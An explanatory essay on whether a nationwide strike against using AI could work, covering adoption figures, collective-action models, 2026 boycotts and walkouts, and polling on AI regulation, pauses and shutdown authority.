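# A Nationwide AI Strike and Whether Societies Could Switch AI Off: Public Response, Costs and Authority

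## What a nationwide AI strike would be

An AI strike is an organised refusal by many people to use artificial intelligence (AI), or to do work that AI depends on, until a demand is met. In a nationwide AI strike, a large share of a country's population would take part. Strikers might want job protection, slower AI development, or for the government to switch certain systems off. The last demand raises the question of who could switch them off, since most people who can refuse to use an AI system have no power to do so.

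No country appears to have had such a strike by early December 2026, and no published scenario that examines one in detail has been found. The nearest thing is probably Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest that a US campaign group called for 20 October 2026. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) put the turnout at one college campus in the dozens. Anyone reasoning about a national strike therefore has to draw on other kinds of events, such as boycotts, outages, bans and one withdrawal of two AI models under government pressure, and will quickly make mistakes if they confuse these terms.

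### Strikes, boycotts, bans and shutdowns

People use "AI strike" for at least two real things. In a user strike, people stop using AI while the systems keep running. In a labour strike over AI, workers stop working because of what AI is doing to their jobs. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was partly of this kind. *The writers strike is only the beginning* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) lists among the strike's causes the fear that studios would reduce screenwriters to reworking AI-generated scripts. The phrase can also mean AI systems refusing to work, which is a different subject. In rogt's satire *AI robots to go on strike* (2026), for example, a coalition of robots calls a stoppage for December.

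Several neighbouring words describe different acts by different people.

| Action | Who acts | What goes missing | For how long | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User strike | Many users together | Their own use of AI, whoever makes it | Until someone meets the demand, or to a date the strikers set | Each striker, at any moment |
| Labour strike over AI | Workers | Their labour | Usually until a settlement | The workers, often through a union |
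| Boycott | Customers | Their custom, often from one company | Usually open-ended | Each customer |
| Walkout | Workers or students | Their presence at work or in class | Hours or a day | Each participant; it also ends by itself |
| Ban | A government, school or employer | Permission to use or supply AI | Until the rule changes | Whoever made the rule, or a court |
| Suspension | A government or the company | Access, for some users or all | A provisional period | Whoever imposed it, or a court |
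| Shutdown | Someone who controls the system, or can compel those who do | The system, for everyone | Minutes to permanently | Whoever controls it, if the model and the hardware survive |
| Halt to development | Developers, by choice or under law | New and more capable models | Until the developers or the law allow more | Developers or lawmakers |

A boycott is the easiest of these to mistake for a strike. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the historian Rutger Bregman's argument for leaving one company's product. His model is the Montgomery bus boycott, which had a narrow target rather than taking on all of American segregation at once. Someone who follows his advice can switch to a rival chatbot, but a user striker can't, because the strike covers AI from every company.

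During a user strike, participants stop using AI but the systems keep running, so other people can carry on as before and strikers can return to the same systems. A shutdown makes the systems unavailable to everyone. A freeze on development leaves existing systems available but prevents more capable models from replacing them.

Public argument in 2026 has often been about the freeze. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, recounts how nearly 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for an international capacity to pace AI development, and how several company heads backed a related proposal in September. Perez objects that such proposals address how fast developers build new systems but not how anyone would stop one already at work. The same objection would apply to a strike that won a freeze, because every AI system the strikers had refused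 to use would still be running.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. For users, the effect was much like that of a strike because neither model was available, but they had not chosen the shutdown and could not end it, and it affected only those two models.

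The order rested on a claim to stopping authority, the legal power to require someone to halt or withdraw an AI system. This authority is separate from the technical ability to stop a system. A government may have the authority but no engineers who can access the machines, while a company's engineers can take a model offline within the hour even if no official has the right to order it.

### What strikers would be refusing

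A chatbot relies on several layers of software and hardware, often with different owners. When someone types a question into a phone app, the app sends the text over the internet to an access point that the developer runs. The access point checks the account and passes the request to computers that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. These computers are in a data centre, a building full of servers with its own heavy supply of power and cooling. The servers contain chips designed to do a very large number of calculations at once. The chips have loaded the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Running the question through the weights to produce an answer is called inference. The answer then returns to the phone by the same path.

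People also encounter AI without opening an AI app, because companies build it into other products, such as the summaries above search results or the software that checks card payments for fraud. AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can go on sending emails or placing orders while their owners are asleep.

A user strike acts on the top of this stack, on apps, built-in features and agents, because those are the parts ordinary people use. Shutdowns can act on lower layers, but those have no single switch either, because strong AI systems run across many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says, "There's no single plug to pull."

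Whether a model can be shut down also depends heavily on where its weights are. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the operator can cut everyone off, as Anthropic did. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The developer can take down its own copy and stop offering the file, but it cannot disable the copies that other people already hold. The difference hardly matters to a striker, who can decline to use either kind of model.

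### How many people and firms use AI

The best recent figures for individuals are American. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, including 24% who used them every day, and that 38% of those with jobs used them for work. The survey also found that 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they did, which suggests that this kind of use is hard to notice.

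Those numbers are ten months old and probably too low by now. ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had a little over 900 million weekly users worldwide in late February. By 2 November it had 1.2 billion, a figure the research site Sacra attributes to Adam Fry of OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. It now has more than 100 million paid subscriptions, including business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In July, OpenAI announced that its users included more than two million businesses (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

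Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that had done so rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, when it was 27.6% in health care and social assistance. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and found a share of 40.7% among firms with 250 or more staff, compared with 23.3% among those with one to four.

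Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey's question has changed. In September 2023 the same survey found only 3.7% of firms using AI, but Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and measured use rose from about 10% to about 18%. The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order had the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the next figures may not be comparable with these.

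Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than the Census average. The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Census average is close to the figure for the very smallest firms, presumably because there are so many of them, and a firm that actively uses AI may not have used it in a particular fortnight.

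Adoption figures don't measure dependence, the degree to which people can no longer do a task acceptably, or in time, without AI. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which suggests that most of them could stop with little trouble, but this is much weaker evidence about programmers or call centres. Adoption figures also don't show which firms have a fallback, a tested way to keep a service going without the AI it normally uses, such as an older model, simpler software or trained staff, so two hospitals that give the Census Bureau the same answer could fare very differently in a shutdown.

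### A country where a third of adults stop

In a hypothetical country, a third of all adults stop using AI, first for one day, then for one month, then with no end date. Before the strike, 49 of every 100 adults use chatbots and 24 use them daily, matching the American figures.

Who the strikers are makes a large difference. If 33 of the 100 joined at random, only about 16 would be chatbot users, and the other 17 would have nothing to give up except the occasional AI search summary. So the example assumes that all 33 use chatbots. That is a far more demanding strike than "a third of adults" suggests, because two of every three chatbot users would have to join. In the United States, that would be roughly 90 million people. By comparison, *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a later copy of the forum post, reports that 1.2 million people had joined QuitGPT, the international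 boycott it discusses.

A nationwide AI strike could last a day, a month or indefinitely. A one-day strike is a warning strike, after which people go back to using AI whether or not anyone has met the demand. At least nine of the 33 don't use a chatbot every day, so some of them would give up nothing that day, and subscribers would still have paid for the month. A month-long strike would affect nearly all the occasional users, run past a billing date, and force people who use AI at work to do the job another way or leave it undone. In an indefinite strike, people would have to decide whether to cancel their accounts and rebuild their routines, and the strike would last until they could no longer bear it or the other side gave way.

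A strike also needs to define "stop using AI". In the example, strikers stop using chatbots and other AI apps, turn off AI features wherever the product allows it, and pause any agents, at home and at work. They can still use services whose providers use AI where customers do not see it.

### Hard cases

That last exclusion is there for people like the customer who never uses a chatbot but whose bank screens payments with AI. Under the rule, the customer is on strike, because the bank is the one using the AI. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article from the marketing agency WebFX, argues that people can cancel subscriptions and delete apps but can't avoid AI completely, since it already runs inside search, email, banking, maps and phones. The description is fair, though WebFX sells AI-related marketing and so has reasons to call refusal impractical. The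 bank would keep using AI even if every adult in the country joined the strike. Only the bank, its software supplier, its regulator or perhaps its own staff could change that.

Search summaries are harder to classify. A striker who looks up a train time may trigger an AI summary without asking for one. Ignoring it is in the spirit of the strike, but the search company has already generated it, so the company's count of AI use may not fall. The rule requires strikers to turn summaries off if the search engine lets them. If it doesn't, they are in the same position as the bank customer.

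An AI agent such as OpenAI's Dots, which Faisal describes as always on, can keep working for someone who hasn't looked at a screen all day. That person hasn't stopped using AI until the agent stops too. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to an open-weight model on a laptop hasn't stopped either, although OpenAI would see the same loss of one user as if they had joined a strike.

At work, the two meanings of "AI strike" can overlap. An employee who refuses to use an AI tool that their employer requires is withholding both use and labour, and may be disciplined, unlike someone who deletes an app at home. If enough data centre technicians stayed away from work for long enough, the machines might start to fail, and the strike would shut down AI without a government order.

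Most people who don't use AI aren't protesting. In the Pew survey, six in ten of those who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Some do refuse on principle. *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*, an essay in Persuasion, describes a personal decision made a couple of years ago to have nothing to do with AI, partly on moral grounds, and a resolve that has only grown firmer since. To become a strike, this one-person boycott would need a demand and a great many other people refusing at the same time.

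## Whether enough people could stop using AI together

A strike works by withholding something its target needs. The pressure depends on how much that thing is worth, what share of the people who supply it take part, how easily the target can replace them, and how long the strikers can keep refusing. These factors roughly multiply, so even a very large strike exerts little pressure if the target can replace the strikers within a week.

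If a tenth of a chatbot company's subscribers cancelled and new customers replaced half of them, the company would lose a twentieth of its subscription income for as long as the strikers stayed away. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paid subscriptions brought in $20 a month, the loss would be $100 million a month.

A strike can lead to a new agreement even when only a well-placed minority takes part. When the United Auto Workers struck against Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2023, only about 34,000 of its 146,000 members at those companies walked out, across 44 sites, according to OnLabor's *Innovative Demands from the Year of the Strike* (2023). The union had a new agreement within about two months.

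### Who has something to withhold

Consumers are the largest group, but each one has the least leverage. A subscriber who quits withholds a monthly fee, but a free user who quits may withhold nothing, because the company pays for the computing power to answer each question. One commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* asked whether dropping the free version would help OpenAI by cutting its computing bill or hurt it by worrying its investors. That is hard to work out from outside the company, and the answer changes if free users see advertisements. Consumers can hold out for a long time, though, because most would lose convenience rather than wages.

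Employees who refuse an AI tool but keep working deprive their employer only of the time the tool would have saved. An employer can discipline one person for refusing much more easily than a whole department, so employees need each other more than consumers do. But they may not agree on what they want. Labor Notes describes a conference of teacher activists where many hated AI in the classroom and others thought it could take over some of their drudgery, but they agreed that management should never make it compulsory. A right to refuse probably has the best chance of uniting a workplace, but winning it would leave everyone else free to keep using AI.

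Organising at work is also slow. Zheng, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe a University of Michigan coalition that has brought together librarians, faculty, other staff and students since autumn 2024. When they wrote, it had held a public workshop and was working with other campus groups to maintain an organising space, which is far short of a collective refusal.

AI researchers are few and hard to replace, and many could afford months without pay. They could withhold only the next model, because existing ones would keep running without them. A stoppage at one company would help its rivals, so a strike would have to span several companies and probably several countries. The employees who signed July's call to pace AI development showed that researchers can act together across companies, but they kept working.

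Workers in chips, data centres and power have the most direct control over AI systems, but their actions would take effect on very different timescales. A power cut stops a data centre as soon as its backup supply runs out. If technicians stay away, failures build up over days or weeks. A strike at a chip factory would not stop any AI systems at first, because the chips already in servers keep working.

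The 2026 strike threat at Samsung Electronics was of this last kind. Samsung makes memory chips that go into AI servers, so a long stoppage could have slowed the building of new data centres. But the dispute was about pay and bonuses, and Samsung's workers had good reason to want the AI boom to continue, since it was raising the profits they wanted a share of. The threat is evidence that chip workers have leverage, but not that they would use it against AI.

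### How one person can stop a strike from spreading

Most people won't strike alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI strike.

Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must stop using AI before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 stops first. The person with threshold 1 then stops, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

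If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, the first person would still stop using AI, but nobody would be willing to be second. The strike would end with one participant, even though 99 of the 100 people were as willing as before.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are striking now, F(n) will be striking in the next round, and the strike stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group, F(n) = n + 1 for every n up to 99, so one more person joins each round. In the second group, F(1) = 1, so the strike stops at one person.

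Organisers could reverse this by persuading just one other person to stop using AI without waiting for others. With two strikers, people with a threshold of 2 would join, and the strike would again spread to everyone. A tiny turnout is therefore weak evidence that people don't want to strike, and wide support in a poll doesn't reliably predict that they will.

The model assumes that everybody can see how many others have joined. People can see how many others are on a picket line, but they can't tell someone who has given up chatbots from someone who hasn't opened one today. A user strike therefore needs a public count that people trust, or a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed.

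People also watch their own circle more closely than the national total. In UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), economist Richard Holden says that influencers with large followings can set off the rush to join a platform, but so can people with influence in a local network such as a campus. The same people could presumably start an exit, and the local ones may be more useful to a strike organiser than a celebrity whose followers don't know one another.

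### The collective trap

Thresholds don't explain why people wait to join. They may wait because quitting alone is worse than either everyone staying or everyone leaving. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put prices on these outcomes, using more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university were also being asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university deactivate, themselves included. The answers could affect real payments, because the researchers would draw a random sum and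 offer it only to students whose earlier answers implied that they would take it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a deal they wanted.

| Choice, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Quit while everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Quit while others are also asked to quit for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university quits | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

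The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. The students showed no such pattern with map apps, included for comparison, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without them. People who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they still used it for fear of missing out.

It is less clear how far the averages apply to individual students. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would have preferred the platform to be off across their campus, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%.

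The shutdown in the experiment was also conditional. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) told students it would go ahead if the team recruited two-thirds of the students at their university, according to the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45% on average. Only 57% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users agreed to hand over the account name they needed to take part, so the sums come from people who were at least open to leaving. When the team tried an in-person version at the University of Chicago, it got 11 usable responses from active users, which suggests that recruiting two-thirds of a campus would probably be hard.

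Once people have left a trap of this kind, staying out can be easy or hard, and an AI strike would depend on which. The working paper describes a game between two identical users, and some made-up payoffs show the difference. If both use the product, each gets −1. A user who quits alone gets −3. If both quit, each gets 0. Neither will quit first, though both would gain by quitting together.

Whether a joint exit lasts depends on the payoff from returning to the product alone. An empty social network is dull, so the payoff might be −2, and the exit would hold by itself. A student who uses AI when nobody else in the class does may come out ahead, so the payoff might be +2, and each person would be tempted to break the strike. The reward for breaking the strike could grow as more people joined it.

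### The same experiment with AI

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this second case. The researchers asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The two main experiments together included 1,992 parents.

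The price parents would pay rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. An increase in use from 20% to 80% added about $11, or more than 60%. The same effect is encouraging for strike organisers when use falls, because each person who stops makes AI a little less necessary to everyone else. But the figures also imply that parents would still have paid well over $10 on average when only 20% of teenagers used it, so a strike that cut use that far would weaken the pressure to use AI without removing it.

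The researchers also gave some of the parents a warning that high school students with a semester's access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. The warning made these parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but it barely changed what they would pay. It also made them more likely to prefer that no student could use AI (57% said so, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits).

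This result is probably the most useful one for anyone planning an AI strike, because it suggests that a campaign that persuades people AI is dangerous may win supporters for a ban while getting few people to stop using AI on their own. When the parents explained why they allowed AI while favouring a ban, the most common reason, given by about 20%, was that children who didn't use it would fall behind.

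In a follow-up experiment, however, most parents said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. If they meant it, a near-total stop could last even though some people would break a partial one. But these parents were choosing for teenagers, and a worker choosing for themselves, who might lose a promotion, probably feels more pressure to use AI than a parent buying a subscription.

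### Withholding data instead

Some people who can't give up a service could still join a data strike, in which users withhold the clicks, ratings and other records that a company uses to train its systems. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, distinguish this from a boycott. Most boycotts of an online service include a data strike, because people who leave stop producing data, but people can also strike while still using the service, by browsing privately, deleting their history or refusing to rate anything.

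They list four ways such campaigns can reduce a company's income. When customers leave, the company loses their spending and, if enough leave, may also lose the cost advantages of being large. The other two ways depend on data. Missing data makes the product worse, which reduces sales directly and, if the product gets bad enough, may lead other users to leave as well.

The researchers simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, to see how much damage missing data could do. Data strikers and boycotters both deleted their accounts, but data strikers kept using the system as guests while boycotters left. The researchers varied the number of strikers and whether they were chosen at random or shared a trait, such as an interest in documentaries. A moderately sized data strike reduced the accuracy of recommendations to that of the best systems of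 1999. Strikers no longer got personalized suggestions, and everyone else's suggestions were based on less data.

Because this is a simulation, the researchers couldn't observe whether worse recommendations would reduce a company's sales. The simulation also assumes that strikers withhold all their data. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier work in which users who removed only part of their history got recommendations that were as good as before or better, so a partial data strike could help the company.

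The larger difficulty is applying the result to chatbots. A recommender needs to know what each person likes, and it needs new data when new films come out. A chatbot's weights already contain what it learned in training, so it would work just as well if people stopped talking to it, though a data strike might deprive the developer of conversations for improving the next model.

Users can also take their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021) found in simulations that, in some cases, if 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, the rival could get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. That would seriously threaten the larger company, but it wouldn't help people who want less AI. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies users who, instead of withholding their data, coordinate changes to their playlists to influence a recommender. This lets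 them put pressure on the system while continuing to use it.

### The 3.5% figure

Protest organisers often say that a movement can't fail once 3.5% of the population joins it. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, which sounds within reach of a national campaign.

The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–2014, and warned against treating the number as a law.

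The rule applies poorly to an AI strike. It rests on a small number of cases because few campaigns ever got that large, and the ones that did were probably popular and well organised in ways that helped them win regardless of the percentage. The percentage also refers to people who took visible action, often at personal risk, which is a much stronger signal than cancelling a subscription. A government can fall when its soldiers and officials stop obeying, but an AI company that loses many customers in one country can still sell in others.

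If 3.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users quit, it would lose 42 million people. It gained close to 300 million users between late February and early November, and at that rate it would replace the lost users in about five weeks. Twelve million Americans protesting in the streets would have more force, but mostly by frightening politicians rather than by reducing sales.

### What people have tried

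The National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October was probably the largest coordinated protest of 2026 by number of places. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, only that August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable listed more than 20 partner groups, including National Nurses United, a union whose members could do much more than march. Protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI and freeze its development. They also wanted more public participation in decisions about AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

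Activists rallied in 50 cities and campuses, but the counts from individual sites are small. Dozens of people turned out at one New York campus, and about two dozen protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Organisers in Boston predicted two days beforehand that students from seven universities and colleges would attend. No national head count has been found. If each of the 50 places had drawn 100 people, which looks high, the total would have been 5,000, or about one American in 68,000.

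A walkout that size can attract press coverage and recruit organisers, which may be enough for a group two months old. But it is weak evidence that people would join a user strike, because they could take part in the walkout without giving up AI even for that day.

QuitGPT, the boycott of ChatGPT that began in January, had far larger but much vaguer numbers. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes early grievances over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés. At that stage the organisers counted more than 17,000 people who had signed pledges saying they had cancelled or would cancel a subscription.

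The organisers' count jumped after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War at the end of February. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reported a claim of more than 1.5 million people, and FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported a claim of more than 2.5 million. By then the organisers were including people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. The rise from 17,000 to 2.5 million therefore partly reflects a change in what they counted, and neither number shows how many people quit. Even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users who quit for good, they would have made up less than 0.3% of all weekly users at the time.

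Measurements from outside the campaign are better evidence that something happened. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on 28 February. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* adds that downloads fell 13% and one-star reviews rose 775%. These percentages don't show how many people were involved, and someone who deletes the app can keep both the account and the subscription. But given the timing, the deal very likely contributed to these changes.

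Many of those people switched straight to another AI company. Claude's daily downloads in the US passed ChatGPT's for the first time that Saturday, after rising an estimated 88% in a day, according to Tech Newsday. Its weekly downloads were about 20 times their January level, although the research firm Similarweb cautioned that other causes may have contributed. This was a successful boycott of OpenAI, at least for a weekend, but it would have been close to a failure as an AI strike because people who switched were still using AI. ChatGPT's later growth suggests that the boycott didn't do lasting damage to OpenAI's popularity.

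In February 2026, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, called for people to cancel subscriptions with large technology companies to protest against the Trump administration. Targeting subscriptions is a sensible way to make a boycott cost companies money, because it cuts recurring payments rather than free use. But AI was only one of the products targeted and the demand was political, so even a large response would have been weak evidence that people were willing to live without AI.

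No-AI December is closer to a user strike than switching suppliers is, because it asks people to go without AI for a month. Participation is very hard to count, though. If people abstain privately and return in January, a company may see only a small drop in use, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of the holidays. Without a demand and a visible number of participants, it is closer to a personal fast than a strike, but a month is long enough for people to find out which uses they miss.

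None of these attempts tested whether a large share of a country would stop using all AI at once. They suggest that people will act quickly when they have a specific grievance and an easy alternative, but people joining a nationwide AI strike would not have an easy alternative.

### When AI can do the strikers' work

Strikes may also lose their force as AI gets better. Employers have long looked for ways to replace strikers, and an AI system can start within minutes. Unlike human replacements, it doesn't have to cross a picket line and can't join a union. If it can do most of a striker's job acceptably, the employer loses little when the striker stops working.

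Employers can be tempted to use AI to cover for strikers, as a dean at Boston University suggested doing when graduate workers there went on strike. The union objected. According to Oneplanete's *US Unions Take on Artificial Intelligence*, the university then backtracked, denying that it believed AI could replace its teaching assistants or that it planned to replace them. The threat was probably more useful then as a bargaining tactic than as a teaching plan, but it becomes more credible as AI improves.

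The law could take away some of that advantage. A committee of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, hears complaints about the right to strike and already treats bringing in outside labour to replace strikers as a danger to that right. OnLabor's *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros* argues that the committee should also regard replacing strikers with AI as a serious violation, although no such case has come before it. IPPR, a British think tank, wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff before introducing it, and wants unions to have new bargaining rights. Such rules would help most if they took effect before employers automated the work, because a department that has already been automated has no staff left to strike.

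The usual reply is that AI still depends on people to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the cooling. Rutgers reports that research by May and Paris on the 2023 actors' strike found that describing AI as inevitable hides the workers and resources behind its infrastructure, and that noticing them widens the range of possible allies. Automation can even give the few remaining workers more leverage, since a company that has replaced its call centre staff with an automated system depends heavily on whoever keeps that system running.

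When AI replaces workers, their power to disrupt by striking moves to the people who keep AI running, who may not want to use it. A technician with a secure, well-paid job in a data centre has less reason to strike against AI than the office worker it replaced. Power workers would have to find a way to stop data centres without cutting off hospitals and homes, or they would quickly lose public support. They might also lose legal protection, because the labour committee accepts the use of replacement workers when a strike would cause an acute national crisis.

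AI companies can replace workers more easily than they can do without public consent. They need permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid, and they need governments to let them operate. People who have lost all their leverage at work can still vote, object to a building permit or refuse to buy. Political action therefore becomes more important as workplace action gets weaker, but strikers would depend on officials to act on their refusal.

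## How the public and politicians would respond

Officials are more likely to act on an AI strike if they think most voters agree with it. American surveys from 2026 suggest that many would agree with at least part of it, but pollsters have asked about several attitudes that are easy to confuse: disliking AI, wanting new laws, wanting AI stopped for everyone, and being willing to give it up alone. Someone can hold any one of these attitudes without holding the next.

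### Disliking AI

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% thought it did more good and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about people's day-to-day lives without offering "equal" as an answer, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. It surveyed 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Much of the gap between 39% and 55% probably comes from people who would have chosen "equal" if they could, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

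People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. When YouGov (2026) asked about effects so far, 43% said AI had affected society negatively, but only 26% said the same of their own lives, and 30% said it had affected their lives positively. Someone who thinks AI has hurt society but helped them may well support a strike's demand, though they have little personal reason to join.

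Young adults could be the easiest to recruit to a strike and also have the most to give up. Gallup found that 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds thought AI did more harm than good, up 11 points in a year. In the Pew survey, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

### Regulating AI, pausing it and banning it

Support for regulation is high, even among people who use AI heavily. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among heavy users, 63% thought it had done too little.

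Poll questions about speed come closer to the demand for a freeze, but someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want it to continue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said in late September that it was moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The headline finding of a CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

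Pollsters have also found large majorities for a pause. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work, until stronger regulations were in place, on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. Common Dreams reports that in a 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban "superintelligent" systems outright.

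These majorities depend heavily on which alternatives respondents are given. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, offered 1,007 likely voters the same bans against different alternatives in a June poll, *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban building more powerful AI, or have no AI regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
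| Ban building more powerful AI, or require safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Ban new local data centres, or allow them with no AI regulation | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban new local data centres, or allow them with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds once voters could choose safety measures instead. Most people who chose the ban seem to have wanted some action on AI and would have accepted less than a ban. A government facing a strike could probably win over much of the public by offering rules, even if the strikers disliked the offer.

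In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. This shows less support for a shutdown than it appears to, because the question didn't specify who would control the switch, when they could use it or what would stop working. Someone can also want a switch to exist while hoping nobody ever uses it. Neither this question nor those about pauses and bans covered switching off the AI that people already use.

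### Giving it up oneself

These questions also don't cover whether people would stop using AI themselves, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. Worry doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. The parents described earlier, who wanted AI banned for all students but kept paying for their own child's access, fit the same pattern.

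However, one survey found that AI use fell. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, and the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July. The share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. School holidays can't explain all of this, because non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%. Some people may have quit on principle, but others may have lost interest or stopped noticing AI inside other products. Annenberg didn't ask why, and ChatGPT kept adding users worldwide that year, so this is weak evidence that the public is ready to strike.

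### Data centres and the midterm elections

Opposing a data centre is much easier than giving up AI. A resident can object to a building permit and still use a chatbot, and local officials often have the power to reject the permit. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

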